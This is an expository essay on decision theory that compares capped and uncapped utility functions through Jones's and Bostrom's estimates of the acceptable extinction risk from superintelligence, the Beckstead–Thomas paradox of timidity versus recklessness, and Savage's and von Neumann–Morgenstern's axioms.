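That growth brings utility under the safe option closer to the cap. With γ = 2, utility today is 1 below the cap, and the gap shrinks by 2% a year. Jones discounts the future at a combined rate of 2% a year, which allows for impatience, births and deaths. The discounted average gap is therefore 0.5, so the safe option has an average utility of 6.5 out of 7. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%. With γ = 3, the gap starts at 0.5 and shrinks faster, so average utility is about 6.33 out of 6.5 and the largest acceptable risk is 2.6%.

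A society that discounts the future less gives more weight to distant years, when ordinary growth will already have brought people's utility close to the cap. Infinite consumption would add little in those years, so the risk worth taking for it falls to zero as the combined discount rate approaches zero.

A cap does not guarantee caution, however. Jones also tries γ = 1.01, which gives a cap of 106. Present utility is still 6, so people in the model have less than 6% of the maximum and would accept a 93% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. With log utility or anything less curved, they would accept any risk short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists have mostly used values of γ above 1.

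The acceptable risk on this curve also depends on income. With γ = 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average has a utility of 3 out of a maximum of 7, and would accept a risk of up to 57% for unlimited consumption. Someone who consumes twice the average has a utility of 6.5 and would accept only up to 7%. (Both figures ignore future growth.) Jones argues more generally that the poor should be more willing than the rich to take such a gamble, which makes it hard to say what risk is acceptable for humanity as a whole.

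### Jones's exception for longer lives

The acceptable risk is higher if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If AI brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk then rises from 7.1% to 30.4% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 26.9% with γ = 3. If it instead brings growth of 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 29.0% with γ = 2 and 26.5% with γ = 3.

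Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. He caps how good a year of life can be, but not the total utility of all the years that people live. Halving the death rate lowers the combined discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the total by a third if yearly utility is constant. For this gain alone, a society would accept an extinction risk of up to 25%. Infinite consumption would raise that limit by another 5 percentage points with γ = 2, and by 2 points with γ = 3.

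Less discounting has the opposite effect here. In one of Jones's examples, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because longer lives and the larger population they bring count for much more.

This depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 10% of the population dying. Jones says many people think the first is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. It also depends on valuing the second century of life as highly as the first, apart from discounting. An agent might reasonably have diminishing marginal utility for years of life as well as for consumption.

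### Bostrom's model of longer lives

Bostrom (2026) includes that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive today and asks when they should want someone to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately.

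If every year counts equally, launching now is better than never launching as long as the chance of surviving times 1,400 years is more than 40 years. Bostrom therefore finds that a launch increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. He compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery will die soon anyway.

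He then makes the model more realistic by discounting future years at 3%, assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and letting the marginal utility of life diminish. He models this diminishing utility with a power function that has a relative risk aversion of 0.26, a typical value in health economics. The utility of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is then proportional to x^0.74.

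The first row below is Bostrom's result. The other rows apply his formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Value of never launching, in years | Value of a successful launch, in years | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Add a life twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% |
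| Add diminishing marginal utility | 18.2 | 65.1 | 61% |

Diminishing marginal utility lowers the largest acceptable risk by only about 11 percentage points, because the curve x^0.74 bends gently and a successful launch is worth more than three and a half times as much as never launching.

In most of Bostrom's calculations, society can also postpone the launch while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Diminishing marginal utility then moves the best launch time from 6.7 years, when the risk is about 25%, to 8.4 years, when the risk is about 21%. If the risk starts at 20%, diminishing marginal utility moves the best launch time from immediately to 1.1 years later.

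### Is Bostrom's utility function capped?

Bostrom's main utility function is concave but has no cap, since x^0.74 grows without limit as x increases. Without discounting, a long enough life would therefore justify any risk of immediate death short of certainty. At a discount rate of 3% a year, however, even an endless life at today's quality is worth only 33.3 discounted years, and only a better quality of life can raise that total.

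In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that this would not happen in the versions with discounting and diminishing marginal utility. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting accounts for nearly all of this effect. With all the table's assumptions in place, extending life from 1,400 to a billion years raises the largest acceptable risk only from 61% to 62%. Without discounting, the utility function x^0.74 would allow a risk above 99.999% for a billion years.

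Discounting also explains most of the caution in another of Bostrom's examples. He says that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. At a 3% discount rate, raising life expectancy from 40 to 80 years increases its discounted value only from 18.2 to 23.5 years. An agent without diminishing marginal utility would therefore need a 77% chance of surviving to accept the gamble, and the power function raises this to 83%.

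As a check, Bostrom repeats the calculation with a capped function, the exponential. He sets its curvature so that relative risk aversion is 0.26 at the value of a successful launch, which corresponds to a scale k of about 250 discounted years. The 18.2 years that people already expect give 7% of the maximum utility, and the 65.1 years after a successful launch give 23%. Both are on the nearly straight part of the curve. In a choice between launching now and never launching, this agent accepts a risk of up to 69%, which is higher than the agent with the uncapped power function accepts.

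The exponential agent would refuse a 99% chance of doubling only if it already expected more than k · ln 99, or about 1,150, discounted years, which is far more than anyone in the model expects.

Bostrom also discusses a much lower cap in the paper, which he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little value. His average person is a little over 30 and has 40 years left under the safe option, which is already enough to reach the cap. He accepts that this view would justify waiting significantly longer, although a better quality of life would still count as a gain.

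Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence of how much someone would risk at 30 to live for centuries, which depends on the shape of the curve.

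### The objection that people care about more than their own years

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects to considering only existing people while also measuring their welfare narrowly. A count of quality-adjusted years leaves out people's desire for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the approach as a complete moral view, but thinks it may be one part of a better one and that studying one part at a time is useful. The paper does discuss concern for children, which favours a later launch, but he points out that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He says a preference for humanity's survival belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not done.

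This reply defends the model as an exercise but concedes that the high acceptable risks depend on what the model leaves out. If the agent also values future generations, the safe option contains far more than 40 years of life per person, and a failed launch destroys all of it. Such an agent could have the same curve for its own life-years and still accept much less risk.

Another commenter used Bostrom's version without discounting to test how much a modest concern for the future would delay the launch. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 8 months is best for existing people. If they would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

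Another objection is about who gets the gain. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter points out that, under the simplest model, it would then be worth killing almost 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replies that the model shows only what increases life expectancy and leaves out both fairness and diminishing marginal utility. He adds that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress.

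Diminishing marginal utility alone would not remove this problem. Applying x^0.74 to the choice between 40 and 1,400 undiscounted years lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%. Ruling out the sacrifice of most of humanity would require a much more sharply curved function or a separate principle about killing and fairness.

### How close the safe option is to the cap

Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones follow from the same formula. For the capped functions from both papers, the table shows the largest acceptable risk in exchange for an unlimited gain in the good each function measures. The figures for Jones leave out growth that would occur without taking the risk.

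| Utility function | What the gain consists of | Share of the maximum the safe option already has | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 1.01 | consumption | 6% | 94% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | consumption | 86% | 14% |
| Jones, γ = 3 | consumption | 92% | 8% |
| Bostrom, exponential | discounted, quality-adjusted years | 7% | 93% |

The choice of units matters because people can be close to the cap in one good and far from it in another. On Jones's curve with γ = 2, an average American's year of life has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so no amount of extra consumption could make it more than a sixth better. Bostrom's assumption that life becomes twice as good would then require something other than more consumption, such as restored health.

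We can put this limit into Bostrom's model, keeping the 3% discount rate but leaving out diminishing marginal utility for life-years. If a successful launch made each year a sixth better and nobody lived any longer, people should accept a risk of at most 14%. If it also raised life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, the maximum would be 52%.

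## Can any theory take the good gambles and refuse the long shots?

An agent that maximises expected utility refuses some very good gambles if its utility is capped, and takes any long shot with a large enough prize if it isn't. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory with transitive rankings has at least one of these faults. Rankings are transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

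### The devil's trades

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" begins with a story in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8%, and you accept again. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Within an hour, you have made 50,000 trades.

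| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 11 | 100 billion | 98.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, but making all of them looks insane, because you almost certainly die that night. An agent that maximises its expected years of life makes them all, because each trade multiplies the expected number by 9.99.

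In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Francis changes the tickets so that each saves ten times as many lives as the last. This makes refusing harder to defend, because although you might reasonably doubt that your own ten-thousandth year would matter as much as your next one, it is harder to doubt that the ten-thousandth stranger matters as much as the first.

### The three options and the proof

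The general result concerns prospects of the form "payoff x with probability p, and nothing otherwise". Since "a slight drop in probability" is vague, Beckstead and Thomas allow any standard for which probabilities count as close together. They require only that closeness works in both directions, and that the numbers close to any p include a small range on either side of it. Every theory then has at least one of these properties:

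- Timidity: whatever the standard of closeness, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities, p and a slightly lower q, such that x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q, however large the finite payoff y.
- Recklessness: for every finite payoff x and every probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain.
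- Non-transitivity: there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To prove this, suppose that a theory is transitive and not timid.

1. Because the theory isn't timid, there is a standard of closeness under which a large enough payoff makes up for any slight drop in probability.
2. Choose any payoff x and any probability ε above zero. Start with x for certain, lower the probability slightly, and raise the payoff until the new prospect is better. Then do the same again.
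3. After a finite number of steps, the probability reaches ε.
4. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than x for certain. Since x could be any payoff and ε any probability, the theory is reckless.

The third step is simple if every cut of 0.1% counts as slight, because 13,809 cuts bring the probability below one in a million. But the standard might become stricter as the probability falls, so that the cuts shrink and the probability never gets below, for example, 10%. Suppose the probability kept approaching some level s without falling below it. Some range around s counts as close to s, and the probability would eventually enter that range from above. One more slight cut would then bring it to s, and another would bring it below s, which contradicts the supposition.

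The proof doesn't use utilities or multiply anything by a probability, so it applies equally to theories that ignore small probabilities or give extra weight to bad outcomes.

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function has a cap and reckless otherwise. An agent with the uncapped logarithmic function u(n) = ln(1 + n) stops after 999 of the devil's trades if each one multiplies the prize by ten, which leaves it with a 37% chance of 10^999 years. But if each new prize is just large enough to make up for the drop in probability, the agent continues to the 50,000th trade, where the prize in years is a number with about 2 × 10^24 digits.

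### Where a capped agent stops

Now suppose the agent's utility function for years of life is 1 − e^(−years/100).

| Trades made | Years | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.0951 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.6309 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.9970 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.9960 |

The agent accepts three trades and refuses the fourth. It would still refuse if the devil offered a billion years instead of 10,000, because 1,000 years already give it 99.995% of the maximum utility.

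With a scale of 10^10 years instead of 100, the agent accepts eleven trades. It then has a 98.9% chance of 100 billion years and refuses to trade it for a 98.8% chance of a trillion. Each tenfold increase in the scale adds one more trade, so with a scale of 10^49,999 years the agent would accept all 50,000.

The capped agent does well if we judge it by where it ends up. A 99.7% chance of 1,000 years is much better than one certain year, and most people would prefer it to the devil's final ticket. The objection is to the agent's refusal of the fourth trade, considered alone, since its terms are as good as those of the three the agent accepted.

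The earlier limit on doublings applies here too. An agent that never gives up a guaranteed year for a chance below one in a million can make at most 13,808 of the devil's trades, whatever the shape of its utility function.

### The raffle and the coin toss

One could defend the refusal by saying that 1,000 lives is already an enormous payoff, so even a small drop in its probability matters. Beckstead and Thomas reply with an example in which the payoff was unlikely to begin with. A mechanism will save 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a 10% chance. A new version would save ten times as many people, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. Each later version again saves ten times as many people if it works, and one person fewer if it fails.

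| Version | Golden ticket, mechanism works (9.9%) | Golden ticket, mechanism fails (0.1%) | No golden ticket (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,003 | 0 | 0 |

Each version seems clearly better than the one before. By transitivity, version 1,000 is then better than the original, so a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who accepts a timid theory has to reject some comparison of this kind.

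For an agent with an exponential utility function and a scale of 200 lives, the original mechanism has an expected utility of 0.0993 and version 1,000 has 0.0990, so the agent prefers the original. It would accept version 1 but not exchange it for version 2. So it turns down a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more people because of a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

For an expected utility maximiser, choosing between the original and version 1,000 is the same problem as choosing between certainty and a 99% chance, because the raffle divides both expected utilities by ten. But the example shows that refusing the 99% chance can't be defended as a special concern for certainty, since the agent is just as unwilling to go from 10% to 9.9% as from 100% to 99%.

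In the earlier coin toss between 10^10 and 10^80 happy years, the larger prize comes with an extra second of misery on tails, but the probabilities are the same for both options. Suppose the agent has an exponential utility function with a scale of 100 million years, and a year of misery lowers its utility by as much as the first happy year raises it. The extra happy years add about 4 × 10^−44 of the maximum utility, and the extra second takes away about 3 × 10^−16. The agent therefore gives up the larger prize to avoid one more second of misery. It would choose the larger prize only if the scale were above about 270 million years.

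Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity is even less plausible for bad outcomes. Suppose the badness of suffering has a limit and follows the same curve, with a scale of 100 years. An agent with this view would rather face a 99% chance of a trillion years of misery than 1,000 years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional bad years become less bad in this way. This counts against utility functions with a minimum, like the one Blair recommends, as well as functions with a cap.

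### Double or nothing without a cap

Removing the cap causes other problems. Suppose an agent maximises the expected number of people saved. It can save 1,000 people for certain, or it can gamble them all, as many times as it likes, on a 99% chance of doubling the number saved.

| Rounds | People saved if every round succeeds | Chance of saving anyone | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 99% | 1,980 |
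| 10 | 1.02 million | 90% | 926,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^33 | 37% | 4.6 × 10^32 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^304 | 0.004% | 4.6 × 10^299 |

Every round multiplies the expected number of people saved by 1.98, so an agent that maximizes this number always plays again. If the rounds never run out, the agent never stops, and the probability that it saves anyone falls towards zero. An agent with the exponential function and k = 1,000 lives would stop after three rounds, with a 97% chance of saving 8,000 people.

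At 99% odds per round, the worst results would occur only with more people than exist. After 23 rounds, the number who could be saved reaches 8.4 billion, roughly the world's population, and the chance of success is still 79%. Worse odds cause trouble in fewer rounds. At 51%, the agent still plays ten rounds, even though they raise the expected number saved from 1,000 to only 1,219 and carry a 99.9% chance of saving nobody.

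A participant in an online discussion gave a version with a single gamble. The agent can have a very good future for certain, or take a 10% chance of a future 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. An agent that values futures in proportion to their size takes the gamble, since its expected value is 0.1 × 20 = 2 times that of the certain future. The participant thought this was the wrong choice, but added that views on which extra size adds less and less value are also deeply problematic.

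### Sums that do not converge

Without a cap, an agent can also face gambles that it can't evaluate. The St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility for an agent that counts lives. Adding one life to every prize should make the game better, but its expected utility is still infinite, so the agent has no basis for preferring the improved game.

If outcomes can be bad as well as good, a gamble may have no expected value. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, 2^n people live when n is odd, and 2^n people die when n is even. The expected value would be the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, but its running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

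The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised the Pasadena game, in which the gains and losses are 2^n/n instead. The sum is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, or about 0.69. But if we reorder the terms to take two gains for every loss, they add up to about 1.04, and other orders give any total we like. An agent needs a further reason to treat one order as the right one.

Refusing to play St Petersburg games doesn't solve the problem, because if every option carries even a one in a trillion chance of leading to one, every option has infinite expected utility. If utility has a cap and a minimum, the sum that gives an option's expected utility converges to the same finite number whatever order its terms are added in.

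### A gamble better than each of its outcomes

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to a similar problem even without expected utility. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is also an x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on, with the chance halving each time. For an agent that maximises expected lives, the payoffs could be 1, 3, 13, 105 and 1,681, where each payoff after the first is the smallest whole number that makes the gamble better.

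One gamble pays x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, x₃ with probability ⅛, and so on. It never turns out worse than a ¼ chance of x₂ with nothing otherwise, so it is at least as good as that chance and therefore better than a guaranteed x₁. The same reasoning makes it better than x₂, x₃ and every other payoff it could produce.

This conflicts with prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. The gamble is better than each of its own possible outcomes, so by this principle it would have to be better than itself.

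Suppose you play the gamble and win. You would trade your winnings, whatever they were, for another play, and then you would want to trade that result too.

Francis gives a version for the ordinary St Petersburg game that avoids comparing infinite sums. The game pays 1 year of life if the first toss is tails, 2 years if one head comes first, 4 if two heads come first, and so on. If the game stops after 2n tosses, its expected value is n + 1 years, so an agent that maximises expected years prefers this shortened game to n years for certain. (Francis stops the game after n + 1 tosses, which is too few when n is 3 or more.) The full game is better than any shortened one, so it is better than every finite number of years, including every number it could pay.

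A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of some finite payoff to a certain good, so it must also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can build a utopia or search for a way to produce infinite value. If it is reckless, it will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and keep doing so even as success looks less and less likely.

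One could reply that the best way to pursue infinite value today is to help humanity survive and flourish, which is worth doing anyway. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be right, but that it gives us strange reasons for what we do. The main reason not to smoke would be to live until someone discovered how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that it would be suspiciously convenient if the effects of our actions on the probability of infinite value always cancelled out exactly.

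### Why Savage's theorem requires a cap

The principle of prospect-outcome dominance also explains why one of the best-known foundations for expected utility requires a cap on utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave seven axioms, P1 to P7, under which an agent's preferences fit some assignment of probabilities and utilities. He treated each option as an act, which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), he showed that P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many consequences, and he added P7 for acts with infinitely many.

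Savage's axiom P7 brings in the cap. In the version in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), if an act f is better, given some event, than every consequence that an act g could have, then f is better than g given that event. When the event includes every state, this is prospect-outcome dominance. Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility.

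1. Suppose utility has no cap. By P6, we can divide the states into events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.
2. Assign the nth event a consequence with a utility of at least 2^n. Savage assumed that every assignment of consequences to states is an act, so the agent has to rank this one.
3. If we replace every consequence after the first N events with a consequence of zero utility, the shortened act has an expected utility of at least N. By P7, the full act is better than the shortened one. Since N can be as large as we like, the full act is better than every consequence it could have.
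4. By P7 again, the act is better than itself, which is impossible.

The second step is as important as P7. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes the bound to the assumption that every assignment of outcomes to states is an act, together with a division of the states into infinitely many events, none of which the agent treats as impossible.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require a cap on utility. It covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which excludes the St Petersburg game, and every such gamble has a finite expected utility under any utility function. An agent that maximises expected lives saved therefore satisfies all their axioms.

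Other theorists have relaxed Savage's conditions. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms that allow unbounded utility and some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, provided every gamble the agent has to rank has finite expected utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, used a condition called truncation-continuity, which allows any probability distribution with a finite mean. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* drops the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of options.

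So Savage's theorem supports a cap only for someone who thinks a rational agent must be able to rank every conceivable gamble. It also doesn't set the height of the cap, so the axioms allow one too high to make an agent refuse Bostrom's mugger.

### The case for recklessness

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, and illustrates it with a choice between two charities. You could spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks it is the better option however small the chance, although he admits that this goes against his own intuition.

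He distrusts the intuition because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that people find it hard to grasp ever larger payoffs, and that anyone offered such a gamble in real life would suspect a trick.

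These findings are a good reason not to treat a small probability as zero. They are weaker evidence for recklessness, because someone can take a one in a million chance seriously and still deny that a large enough prize would justify accepting any odds, however long.

Wilkinson also argues for recklessness directly, starting from a principle called Minimal Trade-Offs. According to this principle, there is some fixed number below 1 such that we can always multiply a probability by it and make up for the loss with a larger payoff. If the number is 0.999, this is the devil's trade with no limit on how much the devil can raise the payoff. Together with transitivity, the principle implies recklessness. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to give up the principle than to accept recklessness.

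He therefore adds a dilemma for theories that aren't reckless. Under such a theory, there are a guaranteed good v and a probability ε such that no prize with probability ε is better than v. The dilemma depends on whether a large enough prize with probability ε would be better than some guaranteed good smaller than v.

A theory that refuses long shots prefers a modest sure gain to some tiny probability ε of any payoff, however large. If such a theory would always accept a slightly lower probability of winning for a large enough increase in the payoff, then multiplying every outcome by the same number can reverse its ranking, which violates Scale Independence. If it wouldn't, then somewhere between ε and 1 there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even the tiniest payoff at the higher one. A capped agent violates Scale Independence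 but avoids this extreme sensitivity, so the dilemma adds little for someone who already accepts that large stakes call for more caution.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against maximising expected value because we live only once, so our long shots will probably never pay off. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people. For example, suppose a million people each pass up saving one person for certain in return for an independent one in a million chance of saving 10 million. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds, in which case the group saves at least ten times as many people as it gave up.

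If eight billion people each took one such gamble at Bostrom's odds, though, the chance that even one of them would succeed would be less than one in a million. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the world may contain infinitely many people making such choices. Without that assumption, his reply supports accepting some long shots but not all.

Beckstead and Thomas describe how uncertainty about which theory of value is correct can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the agent applies expected utility theory to this uncertainty too, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory it takes seriously ranks the first at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If any of them has no cap, the sum has no cap either.

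Suppose the agent gives a weight of 99% to the exponential function with k = 1,000 and 1% to the uncapped function n/1,000, so that the first life has about the same value under both. This agent accepts a 99% chance of doubling at every stake. But at Bostrom's odds it also gives up one certain life for a prize above about 10^18 lives. An agent that used only the uncapped function would do so for a prize a hundredth as large. So a 1% weight on the uncapped function is enough to remove both the refusal of likely large gains and the protection against the mugger.

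Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, also finds that maximising expected value across moral theories inherits the problem of fanaticism. A blog post, *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, treats this effect of moral uncertainty as a reason to act on the fanatical view. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it could instead be an objection to this way of handling moral uncertainty. An agent that followed the theory it found most probable could give a reckless theory a 1% probability without becoming reckless itself.

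### Giving up transitivity

One could also accept each of the devil's trades but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" need not be transitive. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to agree, but they say that becoming more confident in his view would be a fair response to their paper, since it raises new problems for timidity and recklessness but none for non-transitivity. However, an agent who thinks that one certain year is better than the last ticket will pay to swap the last ticket for the first, and will then want to start trading again. If it could see all 50,001 tickets at once, it would judge each one worse than some other. Wilkinson adds that the most convincing arguments against transitivity assume that there are several kinds of moral value. The devil's tickets differ only in how many happy years they offer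 and how likely they are to work.

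## Is the refusal a mistake, or only a preference?

If every transitive theory is either timid or reckless, one response is to accept timidity and deny that the capped agent has done anything wrong. Two commenters on *Against Expected Utility* gave this response. VincentYu wrote that a utility function is, by definition, the function whose expectation a rational agent maximises, so it only encodes the choices the agent would make in hypothetical situations. Mennen added that this differs from a function arrived at in another way, such as by declaring utility proportional to the number of lives saved. On this view, the agent makes no mistake in refusing a 99% chance of doubling, because it prefers the certain rescue.

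### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The reply relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which starts from conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
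- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a high enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than B, and a low enough chance is worse than B.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, which we can work out from the agent's choices. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving 2,000 people has a utility of 1, the utility of saving 1,000 is the probability at which the agent considers a chance of saving 2,000, and otherwise saving nobody, as good as saving 1,000 for certain. That probability is 73.1% for the exponential agent with k = 1,000 and about 99.999% for Houshalter's agent.

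This makes it circular to say that Houshalter's agent refuses because 2,000 lives have only 0.001% more utility. The 0.001% summarises how the agent gambles, including this refusal. According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the cardinal nature of their utility function had any normative significance.

The axioms do not determine how much risk is too much. If gambles have finitely many outcomes, an agent that maximises expected lives satisfies the axioms just as a capped agent does. Kosonen argues that Continuity requires a cap if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Without a cap, some St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, and so does any chance of playing it, however small. This violates Continuity, which requires that a low enough chance of playing be worse than a modest certain good.

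### What each side has shown

Houshalter answered, "I understand the VNM theorem. I'm objecting to it." Houshalter thought it silly to settle the matter by definition, and offered to use another word, such as "value function", instead of "utility". For Houshalter, the question was which system would tell us what to do, and each system should be judged by how closely its decisions match the ones we would make ourselves. Another commenter asked why anyone would need a system for making choices they were going to make anyway.

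That question overlooks the distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* between theories of how people should decide and theories of how they do. Houshalter wanted a theory of the first kind and tested it against considered judgements about particular gambles. Such a test is more useful if, as VincentYu remarked, people's choices are too inconsistent for them to have utility functions. They would then have to decide which function to adopt, and could reasonably reject one that implies choices they disagree with.

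VincentYu and Mennen are right that an agent with a capped utility function isn't necessarily confused or inconsistent. But this defends only an agent that really has those preferences. Someone who adopts a cap solely to stop the mugger, and then finds that it rules out a rescue they strongly favour, has chosen a function that doesn't match their own preferences.

Houshalter's example doesn't show a flaw in expected utility. Someone who would accept the gamble with 1,000 lives at stake can choose a function with a higher cap. The stronger objection comes from someone who would accept a 99% chance of doubling at every stake, with the prize growing as large as necessary, but refuse every long shot. No utility function fits both preferences, so this person has to reject one of the axioms. Houshalter rejects Independence.

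The two sides also disagreed about repeated bets. *Against Expected Utility* begins by claiming that maximising expected utility is optimal as the number of bets approaches infinity, because good and bad luck cancel out. VincentYu said that utility functions have nothing to do with repetition, and Mennen called the argument a straw man that nobody uses to defend expected utility. Kosonen treats it as one of two arguments for the theory, but finds it inadequate because it depends on which gambles come up. In her example, Satan offers humanity a bet every fifty years, 20 million times in all. Each loss brings fifty years of torture, and the chance of ever winning is one in Graham's number, which is vastly larger than 3^^^^3. Maximising expected utility without a cap means accepting every time, even though refusing would almost certainly turn out better.

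### Does the cap describe outcomes or an attitude to risk?

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent has its preferences. Beckstead and Thomas discuss two explanations for a cap. The value of outcomes might be limited, so that beyond some point more lives make the world hardly any better. Or value might keep growing while the agent is averse to risk about value itself, which they call "pure" risk aversion. Both can produce the same choices among gambles, but they commit the agent to different claims about value.

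If the exponential function with k = 1,000 measures how good outcomes are, going from 5,000 people saved to 10,000 adds 0.0067 of the maximum value, while going from none to seven adds 0.0070. Anyone who explains the cap by limited value must therefore say that saving a second 5,000 people improves the world less than saving the first seven. This comparison involves no risk, so caution about risk can't make the claim easier to accept.

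The explanation also requires facts about how much better one outcome is than another that don't depend on anyone's choices among gambles. Beckstead and Thomas note that some philosophers, including John Broome, think the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous, and use expected value theory to define the answer. If these philosophers are right, saying that outcomes hardly improve near the cap redescribes the refusal without giving a reason for it.

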